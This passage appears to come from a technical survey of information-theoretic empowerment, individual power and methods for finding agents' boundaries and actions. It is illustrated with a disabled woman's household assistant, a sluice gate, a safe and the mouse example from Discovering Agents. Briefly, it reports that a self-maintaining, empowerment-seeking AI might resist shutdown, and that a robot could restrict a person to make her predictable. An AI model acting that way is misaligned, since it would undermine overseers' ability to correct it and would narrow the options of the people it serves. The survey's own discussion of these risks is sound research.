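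The 2005 definition therefore gives a reason to leave out parts that respond to disturbances the agent can't foresee. The reason is weaker in Capdepuy's version, where a larger agent that also sensed the reversals could keep correcting them. This reason doesn't exclude the lamp or the daughter in either version.

### Charging for size

Large bodies take more resources to maintain, so one could limit an agent's size by penalizing it. Salge and colleagues describe Polani's idea that information is a "currency of life" and that processing it uses some of an organism's resources. They expect evolution to reduce highly developed eyes in a fish population that lives in permanent darkness, because the fish don't need them. More generally, evolution should select against sensors and actuators that add nothing to an organism's control.

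Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, divide an agent's control by the energy it uses. Their empowerment per joule is the highest value of

I(A; O) / E[c(A)]

over all mixes of action sequences, where O is the final observation and c(A) is the energy that a sequence of actions requires.

This prevents unlimited growth, but it can favour agents that are too small. Suppose moving the wheelchair to any of the eight places takes 100 joules, and setting the lamp either way takes one joule. The chair alone has 0.03 bits per joule, the chair and lamp together have about 0.04, and the lamp alone has 1. A rule that chose the most efficient agent would choose the lamp alone.

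If the formula subtracts a penalty for energy instead of dividing by energy, the designer would be choosing the agent by setting the penalty. At 0.02 bits per joule, the chair and lamp together score 1.98, compared with 1 for the chair alone and 0.98 for the lamp alone. At 0.05 bits per joule, only the lamp has a positive score.

Takahashi and Hayashi don't propose their measure as a way to find agents. They say comparisons are meaningful only if the boundary of the energy accounting, the horizon, and the resolution of the measurements are all stated. If the measure counts only the extra energy that control requires, it also needs a definition of doing nothing.

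They show why the boundary matters with a companion measure, learning per joule. If a system receives blank memory from outside its accounting boundary, and the energy needed to supply that memory isn't counted, the system can in principle store information while giving off almost no heat inside the boundary, so its apparent efficiency has no limit. Measuring learning per joule therefore requires a boundary as much as measuring empowerment does.

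### Self-maintenance as a boundary

Living things seem to draw their own boundaries. A bacterium's chemistry, for example, builds the membrane that holds it together. Enactive cognitive science, which grounds the mind in a living being's practical activity, generalises this as organisational closure, meaning a network of processes that generate and sustain its identity under precarious conditions and form a unit. With this account, we can identify the woman's body without listing her goals. We also have a reason to exclude the lamp, which doesn't help keep her alive and doesn't depend on her body to keep working.

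Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, consider whether empowerment could give such an agent a motive that comes from its own situation and not from a designer. They argue as follows:

1. An agent with a precarious existence has to keep meeting its needs for energy and materials.
2. To do this, it must be able to change its surroundings and observe the changes.
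3. Empowerment measures this ability. At zero, the agent can do nothing to recover, so zero empowerment marks its death.
4. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves the organisation it needs to go on doing so.

They prefer empowerment to a single variable such as the energy level because a robot can be switched off with a full battery, whereas switching it off always reduces its empowerment to zero. Empowerment also falls when an agent is in danger, before any damage occurs. For example, an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind has less dependable control near the edge, because a gust could end its ability to act.

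The argument is circular because maintaining empowerment means preserving the capacity to maintain empowerment. This circularity could be as harmless as it is in clustering if physical facts about which processes sustain which others left only one or a few possible agents. But Guckelsberger and Salge don't claim to have shown this. They define sensors and actuators for "any arbitrary separation" between agent and world, and they say that maximising empowerment does not by itself create a precarious existence. They also acknowledge that their argument assumes the boundary has already been established, and that it is unclear whether the agent would maintain it. In this account, self-maintenance has to supply the boundary before anyone can calculate empowerment.

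Defining an agent as something that maintains itself also leaves several candidates. The woman's cells maintain themselves, her body does too, and perhaps so does a household in which she and her daughter care for each other. Guckelsberger and Salge note that empowerment applies at different levels of a hierarchy, so it doesn't determine which of these is the agent. The body is a sensible choice for many purposes, but it leaves out the wheelchair, which she may rely on more than on some parts of her body.

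The connection between zero empowerment and death also depends on the horizon. Under a general anaesthetic, the woman has no empowerment over the next ten minutes, but she is alive. Guckelsberger and Salge use "death" to mean that the agent can't recover by itself, so the horizon has to be long enough for her to wake up.

One could also object that "maintenance" already implies a standard, because it depends on what counts as the woman continuing to exist. A defender of the enactive view can reply that her heart and lungs depend on each other whether or not anyone values them. This reply works for clear cases like hers, but it doesn't determine how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

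*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) offers a different physical criterion. It claims that only living agents harness entropy, roughly physical disorder, to generate actions from within, and that simulated "agents" lack true motivation of their own. This criterion would exclude the sluice gate and identify the woman as a source of actions, but it wouldn't determine whether her action is the movement of her hand, the command or the motion of the wheel.

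### A self that can expand

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, start with an agent that is part of its environment. The world can damage its sensors, its actuators and even its policy. The agent is mortal if it can enter a terminal state, which no action lets it leave, so its empowerment there is zero. They expect such an agent to seek empowerment over long horizons because this keeps it away from terminal states.

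They define an action as a variable that changes how one state leads to another. This definition avoids the circularity because it doesn't mention goals, but it would count the movement of the sluice gate as an action.

Christov-Moore and colleagues separate the agent from the rest of the world by proposing that reliable control marks the limits of the self. These limits are "negotiable" and can expand to include other agents whose behaviour is predictable and coordinated with the agent's own. The researchers see this as a route to care, because an AI that depended on people in this way would have a reason to protect their options.

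Reliable control can't establish an agent's initial boundary, because someone must already know whose control to measure. Starting with a woman's hand and adding whatever it reliably controls produces an agent that includes her wheelchair. Starting with the motors of a robot that can push the wheelchair may produce an agent that includes it too. The procedure yields different agents from different starting points, and someone also has to decide how reliable the control must be.

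An expanding self might not be caring, either. A robot could make the woman more predictable, and so more a part of itself, by restricting what she does. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this often backfires in an uncertain world, because capable partners open up more possible futures than restricted ones. That is plausible when the robot needs her help, but less so when it doesn't.

In the cited experiments, agents showed care for a partner only when their own drive included the partner's condition. Merely being able to observe that condition was not enough. This is some evidence that an expanded self can produce care, but the expansion was part of the agents' design and did not result from reliable control.

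Another problem is that a self-maintaining AI might resist being shut down, as Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge. Guckelsberger and Salge expect a robot that maintains its empowerment to do so. But an assistant doesn't need to be self-maintaining. A designer could use self-maintenance to identify the woman as the agent to be served without making the robot mortal.

### The part of the circularity that remains

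Empowerment removes the link from actions to values, but agents are still defined by their goals, and actions by the agents who perform them. The formula supplies neither definition. Removing the one link still makes the designer's task smaller, because the designer must identify the woman and her possible actions but not her preferences.

The remaining choice of boundary matters more in some cases than in others. Opening the heavy door adds one bit whether the agent is the woman and her wheelchair or also includes the lamp, so a designer who is unsure about the lamp can safely let the robot open the door. But choosing between the controller and the wheel as the boundary does matter, because it changes which modification to the chair scores highest.

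People would usually settle that case by asking which variables the woman uses to get what she wants. But this refers to her goals, which empowerment was supposed to avoid. To avoid referring to goals, a designer would need a procedure that locates her boundary from physical or causal facts alone.

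## Which actions count as available to an agent

Suppose the designer has decided that the woman, as an agent, ends at her fingertips. The assistant still needs a definition of what she can do with them. She could type any password, including ones that would make her a billionaire, but she will never find out what those are. Her empowerment depends on whether typing those passwords counts as an action available to her.

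Cannell discusses several problems of this kind in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He calls them Cartesian objections, after René Descartes, who thought of the mind as separate from the physical world. The simple definition of empowerment treats an agent as a black box outside the world that can always send any signal. Real agents are physical things that someone can disconnect, and they can't work out every useful sequence of signals.

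### Mirrors and echoes

An agent that maximises its influence over its own observations may gain most by watching itself. Cannell points out that in a text-based world, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would give it nearly the maximum influence over what it reads. A mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world.

Suppose the woman can make 32 facial expressions and can see them only in a mirror. Fixing a mirror to her wheelchair would add 5 bits to her influence over what she sees, while opening the kitchen door would add 1 bit. An assistant with time for only one job would therefore fit the mirror.

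Cannell's remedy is to measure influence over states of the world instead of observations. The woman's expressions then count whether or not she can see them, so the mirror adds nothing and the door still adds 1 bit. But her expressions are still worth 5 bits, more than the choice among all 16 places in the living room and kitchen, which is the same problem as with the ten lamps. An echo command may also still count, because the words on a screen are part of the state too. And the assistant now counts influence that the woman could never perceive, such as the neurosurgeon's patient had over a single neuron.

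### Why no output wire is special

Cannell also considers an agent whose output wire someone has unplugged. If its program identifies the agent's actions with the contents of a particular place in memory, it may keep assuming that what it writes there affects the world. He concludes that an agent has to learn the paths by which it physically influences the world, and keep learning as they change. An assistant would need an equally flexible model of the woman, since a stroke could take away the use of her right hand, and a voice-controlled switch could give her a new way to turn on the lamp.

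*Embedded Agency* uses two imaginary agents to explain why this difficulty isn't just a matter of faulty wiring. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can affect only through the controller and observe only on the screen, so the game's designer has already determined what his actions are. Emmy is a robot who is part of the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kinds of parts as her surroundings, and physics doesn't single out any of them as her controller. If a second robot has the same program and past experiences, it isn't even clear whether her decision controls one robot or both.

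The alternatives open to Emmy are also hard to define. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the five. To calculate what would probably happen if she took the ten, she would have to divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. Treating the choice as an intervention, where the action is set from outside, avoids the division, but only if someone already has a model of what follows from that intervention.

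Adding uncertainty doesn't necessarily produce a good model. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right then appears to lead to the bad things a damaged agent would do. This is the same mistake as with the blanket and the heating, because the damage would cause both the right turn and the bad results.

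### A safe with a six-digit code

Suppose the woman has one try at a safe with a six-digit code, and the outcome is whether the safe opens. She can enter any of a million codes.

A modeller who knows that the code is 482913 would say that it opens the safe and every other code leaves it shut. The woman can bring about two outcomes with certainty, so her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) explains that one action sequence for each reachable state is enough to reach this maximum. The best mix could therefore be 482913 half the time and a single wrong code the other half. The calculation can include the right code because it uses the modeller's knowledge, not hers.

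If all codes are equally likely as far as she knows, each has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe. Knowing which code she entered then gives no information about whether the safe opened, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If she can also leave the keypad alone, she can ensure that the safe stays shut, which raises her empowerment to about half a millionth of a bit.

The code is an unknown part of the starting state, like the lamp's position in the earlier switch example. Calculating the woman's empowerment from both her beliefs and the actual state therefore accounts for her ignorance. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) does this for simulated agents, giving a value to each combination of a state and a belief.

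The higher figure can be defended. Takahashi and Hayashi interpret empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, not as a score for whatever controls the body. On their interpretation, 1 bit correctly describes the woman's fingers and the keypad. An engineer comparing keypads might want this figure. But an assistant that used it would calculate that telling her the code adds nothing, since she already has the full 1 bit. With the lower figure, it would calculate that telling her adds 1 bit, which is surely the more sensible result.

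Limiting her effort doesn't produce the lower figure. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only action sequences whose total effort stays within a set limit. This could exclude a journey that would exhaust her, but it couldn't exclude the right code, which takes no more effort to type than a wrong one.

Cannell gives a harder example than the safe when he points out that each of us could, right now, send out a fairly short sequence of bits that would give us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The secret keys to such accounts often follow mathematically from public information, but nobody has enough computing power to derive them. Ordinary probability theory treats a reasoner as certain of everything that follows from what it knows. If the woman's beliefs included the public information, a calculation based on them could therefore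 count the money as already available to her. *Embedded Agency* lists the problem of combining logic with probability as unsolved.

Cannell suggests that an ideal measure would consider only the states an agent could probably reach, and would treat its future actions as the result of a limited physical computation. He adds that practical approximations might reduce the problem anyway, because they don't search every possible sequence of actions. His ideal measure describes what a solution should do, but someone still has to decide which sequences a particular person could find.

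### Letting actions respond to events

Suppose the code is written in a notebook beside the safe. The 2005 definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the woman can only follow a script such as "open the notebook, then enter 271828". She can't use what she reads, so her empowerment is still 0 bits. If she can choose her entry after reading the code, she can open the safe or leave it shut, which gives her 1 bit.

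Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define a version that allows for such responses. They call it process empowerment:

E = max I(Sₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁ | s₀)

Here s₀ is the sensor reading at the start, Sₙ is the reading at the end, and the remaining terms are the actions and readings in between. The maximum runs over feedback policies, which are rules for choosing each action based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. If every action has only one possible result, feedback provides no new information, and process empowerment equals ordinary empowerment.

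In the main test, a simulated agent started in a narrow area on the left, with a bridge three steps long leading to a large open space on the right. On each step, wind could blow the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and falling into the water was fatal. When empowerment was calculated over fixed action sequences, it fell towards the middle of the bridge because many sequences ended in the water, and an agent that always moved to higher empowerment stayed on the left. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge because the agent could correct its course after each gust.

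In another test, the agent followed a simple instruction to move right along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the middle. Without noise, adding either kind of empowerment got it around the obstacle. With a 20% chance of a random move at each step, only process empowerment did. Tiomkin and colleagues designed these small worlds to bring out the difference between the two kinds, so the results don't show how often that difference matters elsewhere. But people constantly adjust what they do, and a measure that ignores this will underestimate what they can achieve.

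Process empowerment can also overestimate an agent's influence. Suppose a computer decides at random each morning whether to heat the woman's building, and a panel in her hallway announces the decision an hour before the heating starts. She can't influence the decision or the panel. But the panel's reading is one of the intermediate observations in the formula, and it perfectly predicts whether her flat will be warm, so the formula gives her 1 bit of empowerment.

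Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of intermediate observations and random noise. They suggest leaving these observations out of the information being measured while still letting the actions depend on them, though they don't yet have an equally good algorithm for this. This change may not be enough, because if the woman nodded whenever the panel announced heating, her nods would carry 1 bit of information about the heating without affecting it.

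*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) avoids this error by using James Massey's directed information. At each step, this measure counts only what the person's actions add to what earlier states revealed. Her nods add nothing once the panel has announced the decision, so they score 0 bits for the heating. With the safe and the notebook, she still gets at least 1 bit, because her choice of entry determines whether the safe opens even after she knows the code.

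### Replacing free actions with a behaviour model

Feedback lets the woman use the notebook, but it doesn't limit her to strategies she could think of. In a 2020 talk, the AI researcher Alexander Turner, known online as TurnTrout, gives an extreme example in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. There may be a strange series of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it, since human brains aren't secure systems. If power means what you could achieve with the best possible behaviour, you are still very powerful.

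TurnTrout suggests asking how well you could achieve many different goals with your abilities. He would represent a person as an algorithm that takes a goal and a history of observations and produces a way of acting. An algorithm with human abilities would never produce the twitches, so they wouldn't count as available actions. In the discussion, Ben Pace asks how to tell which strategies a person could find. TurnTrout mentions limiting how much history the algorithm receives or how long it can search, but says he has no clean answer yet.

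Heitzig and Potham build a measure of individual power on a similar idea. In place of actions that the person is free to choose, they use a behaviour model, which describes how the person would act for each goal the person might have. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what he or she wanted. The first formula gives C(s, g), the person's capability to attain goal g from state s:

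- C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s does not satisfy the goal and nothing more can happen.
- C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] in all other cases.

Here s′ is the next state, and γ again discounts the future, so goals that take longer to attain count for less. The average E is based on how the model predicts the person will act for goal g and on how other people and the robot are likely to act. Without discounting, C would be the probability of attaining the goal.

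Individual power combines these capabilities over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters, but someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits whatever the exponent.

This gives sensible results for the safe (ignoring the discount for delay). A woman who doesn't know the code can keep the safe shut but has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, so she has almost exactly 0 bits. If she knows the code, she has 1 bit. If she knows it but would mistype it one time in ten, and the exponent is 2, she has log₂(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.86 bits. The result for cryptocurrency keys is also sensible, because a reasonable model predicts that she won't find them.

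### Two certain goals and four uncertain ones

To see what the exponent does, compare two radios. The first has two buttons, and each always plays its own station. The second also has two buttons, but each picks at random between two stations, so there are four stations in all. Suppose the woman's possible goals are to hear a particular station. With the first radio, she can attain two goals with certainty. With the second, she has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals she has. The results, in bits, are:

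| | Two certain goals | Four goals at 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 1 | 1 |
| Individual power, exponent 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 1 | 0 |

With an exponent of 2, the second radio gives her log₂(4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The two radios have the same channel capacity because each lets her send one of two distinguishable signals, even though she can't choose a station on the second.

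Heitzig and Potham prove a general relationship between the two measures for a single choice, where each final outcome is a possible goal and the person always chooses the best action. With an exponent of 1, individual power is at least as high as channel capacity. The faulty call button, for example, gives log₂(1 + 0.5), or 0.585 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.322. With a higher exponent, individual power is at least

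max [ I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) H(S|A) ]

which is mutual information minus a charge for the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. For the second radio, this is 1 − 1 = 0. The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes, because the behaviour model includes them and channel capacity does not.

An exponent above 1 follows from one of the paper's axioms, a preference for reliability. Under this axiom, power increases when some of the chance of attaining a less attainable goal moves to a more attainable one. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 partly for symmetry. If each of k outcomes has a chance of 1/k whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 gives −log₂ k bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. A radio that played one of four stations at random would give the woman −2 bits, while one stuck on a single station would give her 0, though some people would prefer the random one.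 The paper lists the exponent among its "normative parameters", so the measure includes a value judgement here, though not one about the woman's particular goals.

Taking people's mistakes into account changes what an assistant does. Suppose the woman is choosing from a list of films, and she is about 20 times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other film. With an exponent of 2, her power peaks at 2.4 bits, with about 19 films. With 100 films, it falls to 1.5 bits because she so often picks the wrong one. Channel capacity would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits over the same range, so an assistant maximising it would keep adding films. For similar reasons, Heitzig and Potham's robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. If people give the wrong order one time in ten, and delays matter only slightly, it should ask once.

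### Do goals return with the model?

The formula for individual power requires a set of possible goals, but not information about which of them the woman has. Heitzig and Potham describe a version that needs no separate list of goals because every state of the world counts as one. They suggest it because a designer could distort the measure by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. A detailed description of the state would cause the same distortion, since each pattern of ten lamps would then count as a separate goal.

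The behaviour model reintroduces goals in a more serious way. To build it, someone has to find out how people would act if they wanted light, company, or the safe open. Learning this from recordings requires knowing what the people in them wanted, and the woman reaching for the lamp switch may have been trying to call the robot. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing her present goal, but a designer who fits the model to data has to make the same kind of guess about many other people. The designer could reduce the guesswork by giving people goals, for instance by asking the woman to open the safe and watching what she does, but this works only with people who understand the request and are willing to carry it out.

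One can also assume a general form for the model instead of learning all of it. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which people act partly out of habit and partly by pursuing their goals with occasional mistakes. An earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also assumes that people expect the worst from the robot within the limits it has committed to. They say they chose this assumption because it gives the robot incentives to make commitments, not because they think it realistic. The result then measures what the woman could attain if she behaved like the person in the model.

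A person may not have a separate place for a goal. In the discussion of TurnTrout's talk, Daniel Filan gives the example of a program that has finished learning to play an Atari game. It may have a goal somewhere in its network, but there is no obvious input where one could enter a different goal and see what the program does. TurnTrout replies that dividing an agent into goal and algorithm is a useful way to think about power even if it isn't literally true, but he agrees that the lack of a clear division would be a real worry for anyone who tried to implement the idea. The worry applies to an assistant that maximised individual power, because it would have to implement the idea.

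Goals also help to decide what counts as an agent. Suppose the water at the sluice gate is high, and the possible goals are a strong flow downstream and a weak one. If the float opens the gate whatever the goal in the model, a strong flow is certain and a weak one impossible, so the gate's power is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. This improves on channel capacity, which gave the gate 1 bit. But a modeller could instead write that the gate opens when it wants a strong flow and shuts when it wants a weak one, which gives it 1 bit again. This model also fits the gate's record if the gate is assumed to want a strong flow whenever the water is high. To reject the second model, one would have to examine how the float works, or change the mechanism and see whether the gate's behaviour adapts.

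## Methods for finding agents in a physical or causal model

In one formal test for agents, an experimenter changes what a system's actions do and checks whether its behaviour adapts. Other methods look for parts of a system whose current state predicts their future, for patterns that hold together as they move, or for boundaries that separate an inside from an outside. Each method is an attempt to locate agents in a model or a recording.

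### Parts that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, imagine visitors to a distant planet who want to find its living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. The visitors measure many variables over time, such as chemical concentrations, and then look for groups of variables whose past carries information about their own future.

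For each candidate, they divide the variables into a system, S, and its environment, E, and calculate three quantities from one time step, n, to the next:

- A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one.
- A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ) measures how much the system's present state adds to the prediction for someone who already knows the environment.
- nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) measures how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

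*The information theory of individuality* (2020 version) associates a high A* with organisms, a high A with colonies, such as groups of microbes, and a high nC with structures that depend on their surroundings, such as vortices in a fluid.

The first two measures can disagree. Suppose the water in the canal is high half the time and has a 90% chance of staying at the same level from one hour to the next. The gate's position always copies the water level of an hour earlier. The gate's A* is 0.53 bits, since a gate that is open now will probably be open in an hour, but only because the water changes slowly. Once the water level is known, the gate's current position doesn't help predict its next one, so A is zero.

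The theory has no rule for proposing candidates. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to choose a system and its environment, which is over a million for only 20 variables. A computer could score them all, but the scores would not pick out a boundary, because A* and A never fall when the system gains a variable, as Krakauer and colleagues prove. Adding the water to the gate's system raises A* from 0.53 bits to 1. Adding an unrelated clock that moves from one hour to the next raises it to about 4.6 bits, because the clock's current hour fully determines the next one.

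Choosing the boundary with the most empowerment had the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. *The information theory of individuality* suggests a penalty for size, which someone would have to set. Minimising nC alone wouldn't work, since nC is zero both for the whole universe and for a stone that never changes.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the theory to model ecosystems with a stricter rule. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything to the group makes the prediction worse. This rule would give a definite boundary, but no group can meet the second condition when scored by A*, because A* never falls as the group grows.

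Even with a perfect boundary around the woman's body, the household robot could not tell from it which changes in her body are actions, because her reaching hand and her heartbeat both help to predict what her body will do next. In the lecture *First-principles definitions of agents*, Baltieri (2023) lists the absence of action among this theory's limitations.

### Patterns that move

Krakauer and colleagues keep the same variables in the system from one step to the next, which doesn't suit things that move. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule, a "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid, so no fixed group of cells makes up the glider. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) therefore represents a possible agent as a set of variables at particular times, each with a particular value. The woman's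 life, in every detail, would be one such pattern, and her life with one decision changed would be another.

Most patterns are arbitrary combinations, so someone has to choose which ones count as entities. Biehl and Polani treat this choice as an input. One option is organisational closure, the idea of a self-sustaining network. Another, which they developed with their colleague Ikegami, asks whether a pattern is more probable than its parts would make it if they were independent. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls the score specific local integration:

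log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / product of p(each part) ]

The strictest version requires a positive score for every way of dividing the pattern into parts, but many patterns still qualify as entities. Suppose a lamp is on half the time and has a 90% chance of staying as it is for the next minute. The pattern "on now and on in a minute" has a probability of 0.45, while independent parts would give 0.25. Its score is log₂ (0.45/0.25), or 0.85 bits, so the lamp staying on counts as an entity under this definition.

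Actions are harder to define, because the system's rules already determine everything that happens in it, or at least how likely it is. Biehl and Polani's solution is to compare possible histories. An entity acts at time t if there is another possible history in which:

1. an entity occupies the same variables at time t,
2. everything outside those variables is the same at time t, and
3. this entity differs from the first at the next time step.

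Under Biehl and Polani's definition, an entity acts if it could have been about to do something else in the same surroundings, so its next move can't be predicted from those surroundings. The woman acts when she reaches for the switch if, in the same room at the same moment, she could also have been about to keep still. The gate doesn't act, since its next position follows from the water level. This is an improvement on empowerment, which gave the gate 1 bit. But if a slow float counts as part of the gate, two gates in the same water could have floats at different heights and move differently, so the gate would count as acting. Biehl and Polani allow for a stricter definition that requires the surroundings to match for longer, which would also exclude the gate with the slow float.

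The definition handles random events less well, because it can count them as actions. A faulty motor that opens the gate at random would be acting, and so would the woman's arm in a spasm that could not have been predicted from anything in the room. Biehl and Polani agree that random events shouldn't count as actions of agents. They expect the choice of entities or a requirement of goal-directedness to rule them out, but leave defining goal-directedness to future work.

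Perception is defined by how the surroundings affect the entity. One takes all the entities with the same past up to time t and groups their possible surroundings, putting two in the same perception if each possible next step of the entity has the same probability in both. If milk in a closed fridge has no effect on what happens to the woman next, a fridge with milk and one without give her the same perception. These probabilities are well defined only if two entities with the same past can't both occur in one history and later differ.

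These definitions also apply to the ordinary loop between an agent and its environment. A designer who has already separated the agent's internal states from the environment can find the agent's actions by grouping internal states that have the same effect on the environment. The wheelchair controller's four commands reduced to two actions in the same way. The empowerment formula can directly use actions found this way.

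Empowerment can't yet be calculated from a glider's actions. A glider can differ from its alternatives both in which cells it occupies and in the values of those cells, and Biehl and Polani have no information-theoretic formula for differences in which cells are occupied. The definition of an agent as a pattern that can move therefore works with empowerment only for patterns that stay in place.

### Following a disturbance

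Statistics alone can't distinguish two exact copies of a pattern, but an experimenter can, by changing one and seeing whether the other changes. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) defines individuals using such experiments. The experimenter changes the contents of a region of cells in as many ways as possible, and any later region from which the change can be inferred is a descendant of the first. Two lines of descent belong to different individuals if changes to one don't show up in the other.

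One example uses a rule that turns a cell on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on. Under this rule, a square block of cells splits into four individuals, one travelling in each direction. Doubrovinski proves that a block q cells wide has split by step q.

Doubrovinski's method considers every region, so unlike Krakauer and colleagues' method, it doesn't need anyone to propose them. It finds individuals nested inside one another, like cells within bodies within colonies. To find the most natural size, Doubrovinski looks for "autonomous" regions, where changes inside the region reach a later region in full but changes just outside it hardly do. Under the odd-number rule, however, all regions of the same shape are equally autonomous, so none stands out. Doubrovinski suggests that the test would single out some regions in a world with self-repairing membranes, but has not yet constructed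 a world where this provably happens.

The method measures almost the same thing as empowerment, namely how much information an outside change to one region carries into a later one. It therefore also treats everything in a region as free to vary, and doesn't define actions separately. Doubrovinski also says that information doesn't determine which variables an experimenter can set independently. Someone has to specify those variables, just as a designer has to specify the list of actions.

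### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. For someone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

Blankets are central to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living things persist. The theory describes a system with a blanket as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. According to *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025), a blanket consists of the action and perception states through which an agent interacts with its environment. This seems to provide both the boundary and the set of actions that empowerment requires.

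Markov blankets are too easy to find to identify agents on their own. If the water moves the float and the float moves the gate, with no other connection between water and gate, then the float is a Markov blanket for the gate. It is also a blanket for the water, because the formula stays the same when the inside and outside are swapped. Like Abel and colleagues' definition of an agent, this method gives no reason to treat the gate as the agent rather than the canal.

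*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) shows that different papers use non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket, so the same system could have a blanket by one definition and not by another. It also gives a counterexample to the original free energy lemma, a central result, and shows that some steps in the theory need extra assumptions. It doesn't conclude that the general ideas are worthless. For finding agents, the differing definitions are the more serious problem because they affect where the boundary is, whether or not one is interested in inference.

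Bruineberg and colleagues object that the theory's supporters confuse two kinds of blanket, one a statistical tool for working out which variables matter to a calculation and the other supposedly the real edge of a thing. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same idea in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the theory as a modelling tool without claiming that blankets are real edges. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a designer who accepts it has to decide what the model is for before using it to find the woman.

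Raja and colleagues argue that some interesting systems, such as candle flames, have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that nearly all systems with enough variables have one "in the appropriate sense", which includes "soft" blankets that let some influence through. If so, the theory applies very widely, but having a blanket is weak evidence that something is an agent.

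Beck and Ramstead try to find blankets automatically in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). They argue that many of the criticisms apply to fixed blankets, and let the boundary move instead. As *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) describes the method, the input is a recording of many small parts of a system. The algorithm labels each part at each moment as inside, outside or blanket, and assumes that hidden variables, x, change according to

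x(t) = A x(t − 1) + noise

The matrix A has zeros wherever the inside and the outside would otherwise affect each other directly, so all influence between them has to pass through the blanket. The algorithm improves the labels, the estimates of the hidden variables and the matrix in turn until they fit the recording well.

This method could track a woman as she moves and replaces her cells. But it would find a cup just as readily, since a cup's surface is also a Markov blanket. The equations also let every blanket variable influence and respond to both the inside and the outside, so they don't separate actions from perceptions. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* notes that the method finds whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

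### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider. A company that would charge a different price if its customers cared more about cost is an agent.

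Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The causal graph has three variables in a row:

choice → position → cheese

To test for an agent, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each of the three. These are the rule by which the mouse chooses, the effect of the ice, and how often the cheese is on each side. They change one mechanism, give the mouse time to learn about the change, and see whether its rule changes. For a mouse that wants cheese, the results would be:

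| Mouse lands on chosen side | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Left |

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese. Two further experiments show why:

1. The experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
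2. The experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. It then stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, so it had been responding because its choice made a difference.

Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, so the mouse must care about cheese for its own sake. The algorithm labels the choice a decision and the cheese a utility, and assigns both to the same agent.

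The designer can apply the empowerment formula to this result. If the outcome is the mouse's position, its two actions give it 0.19 bits of empowerment. If the outcome is whether it gets cheese, they give it 0.12 bits. The designer still has to choose between these outcomes, and the original graph already specified the two possible actions.

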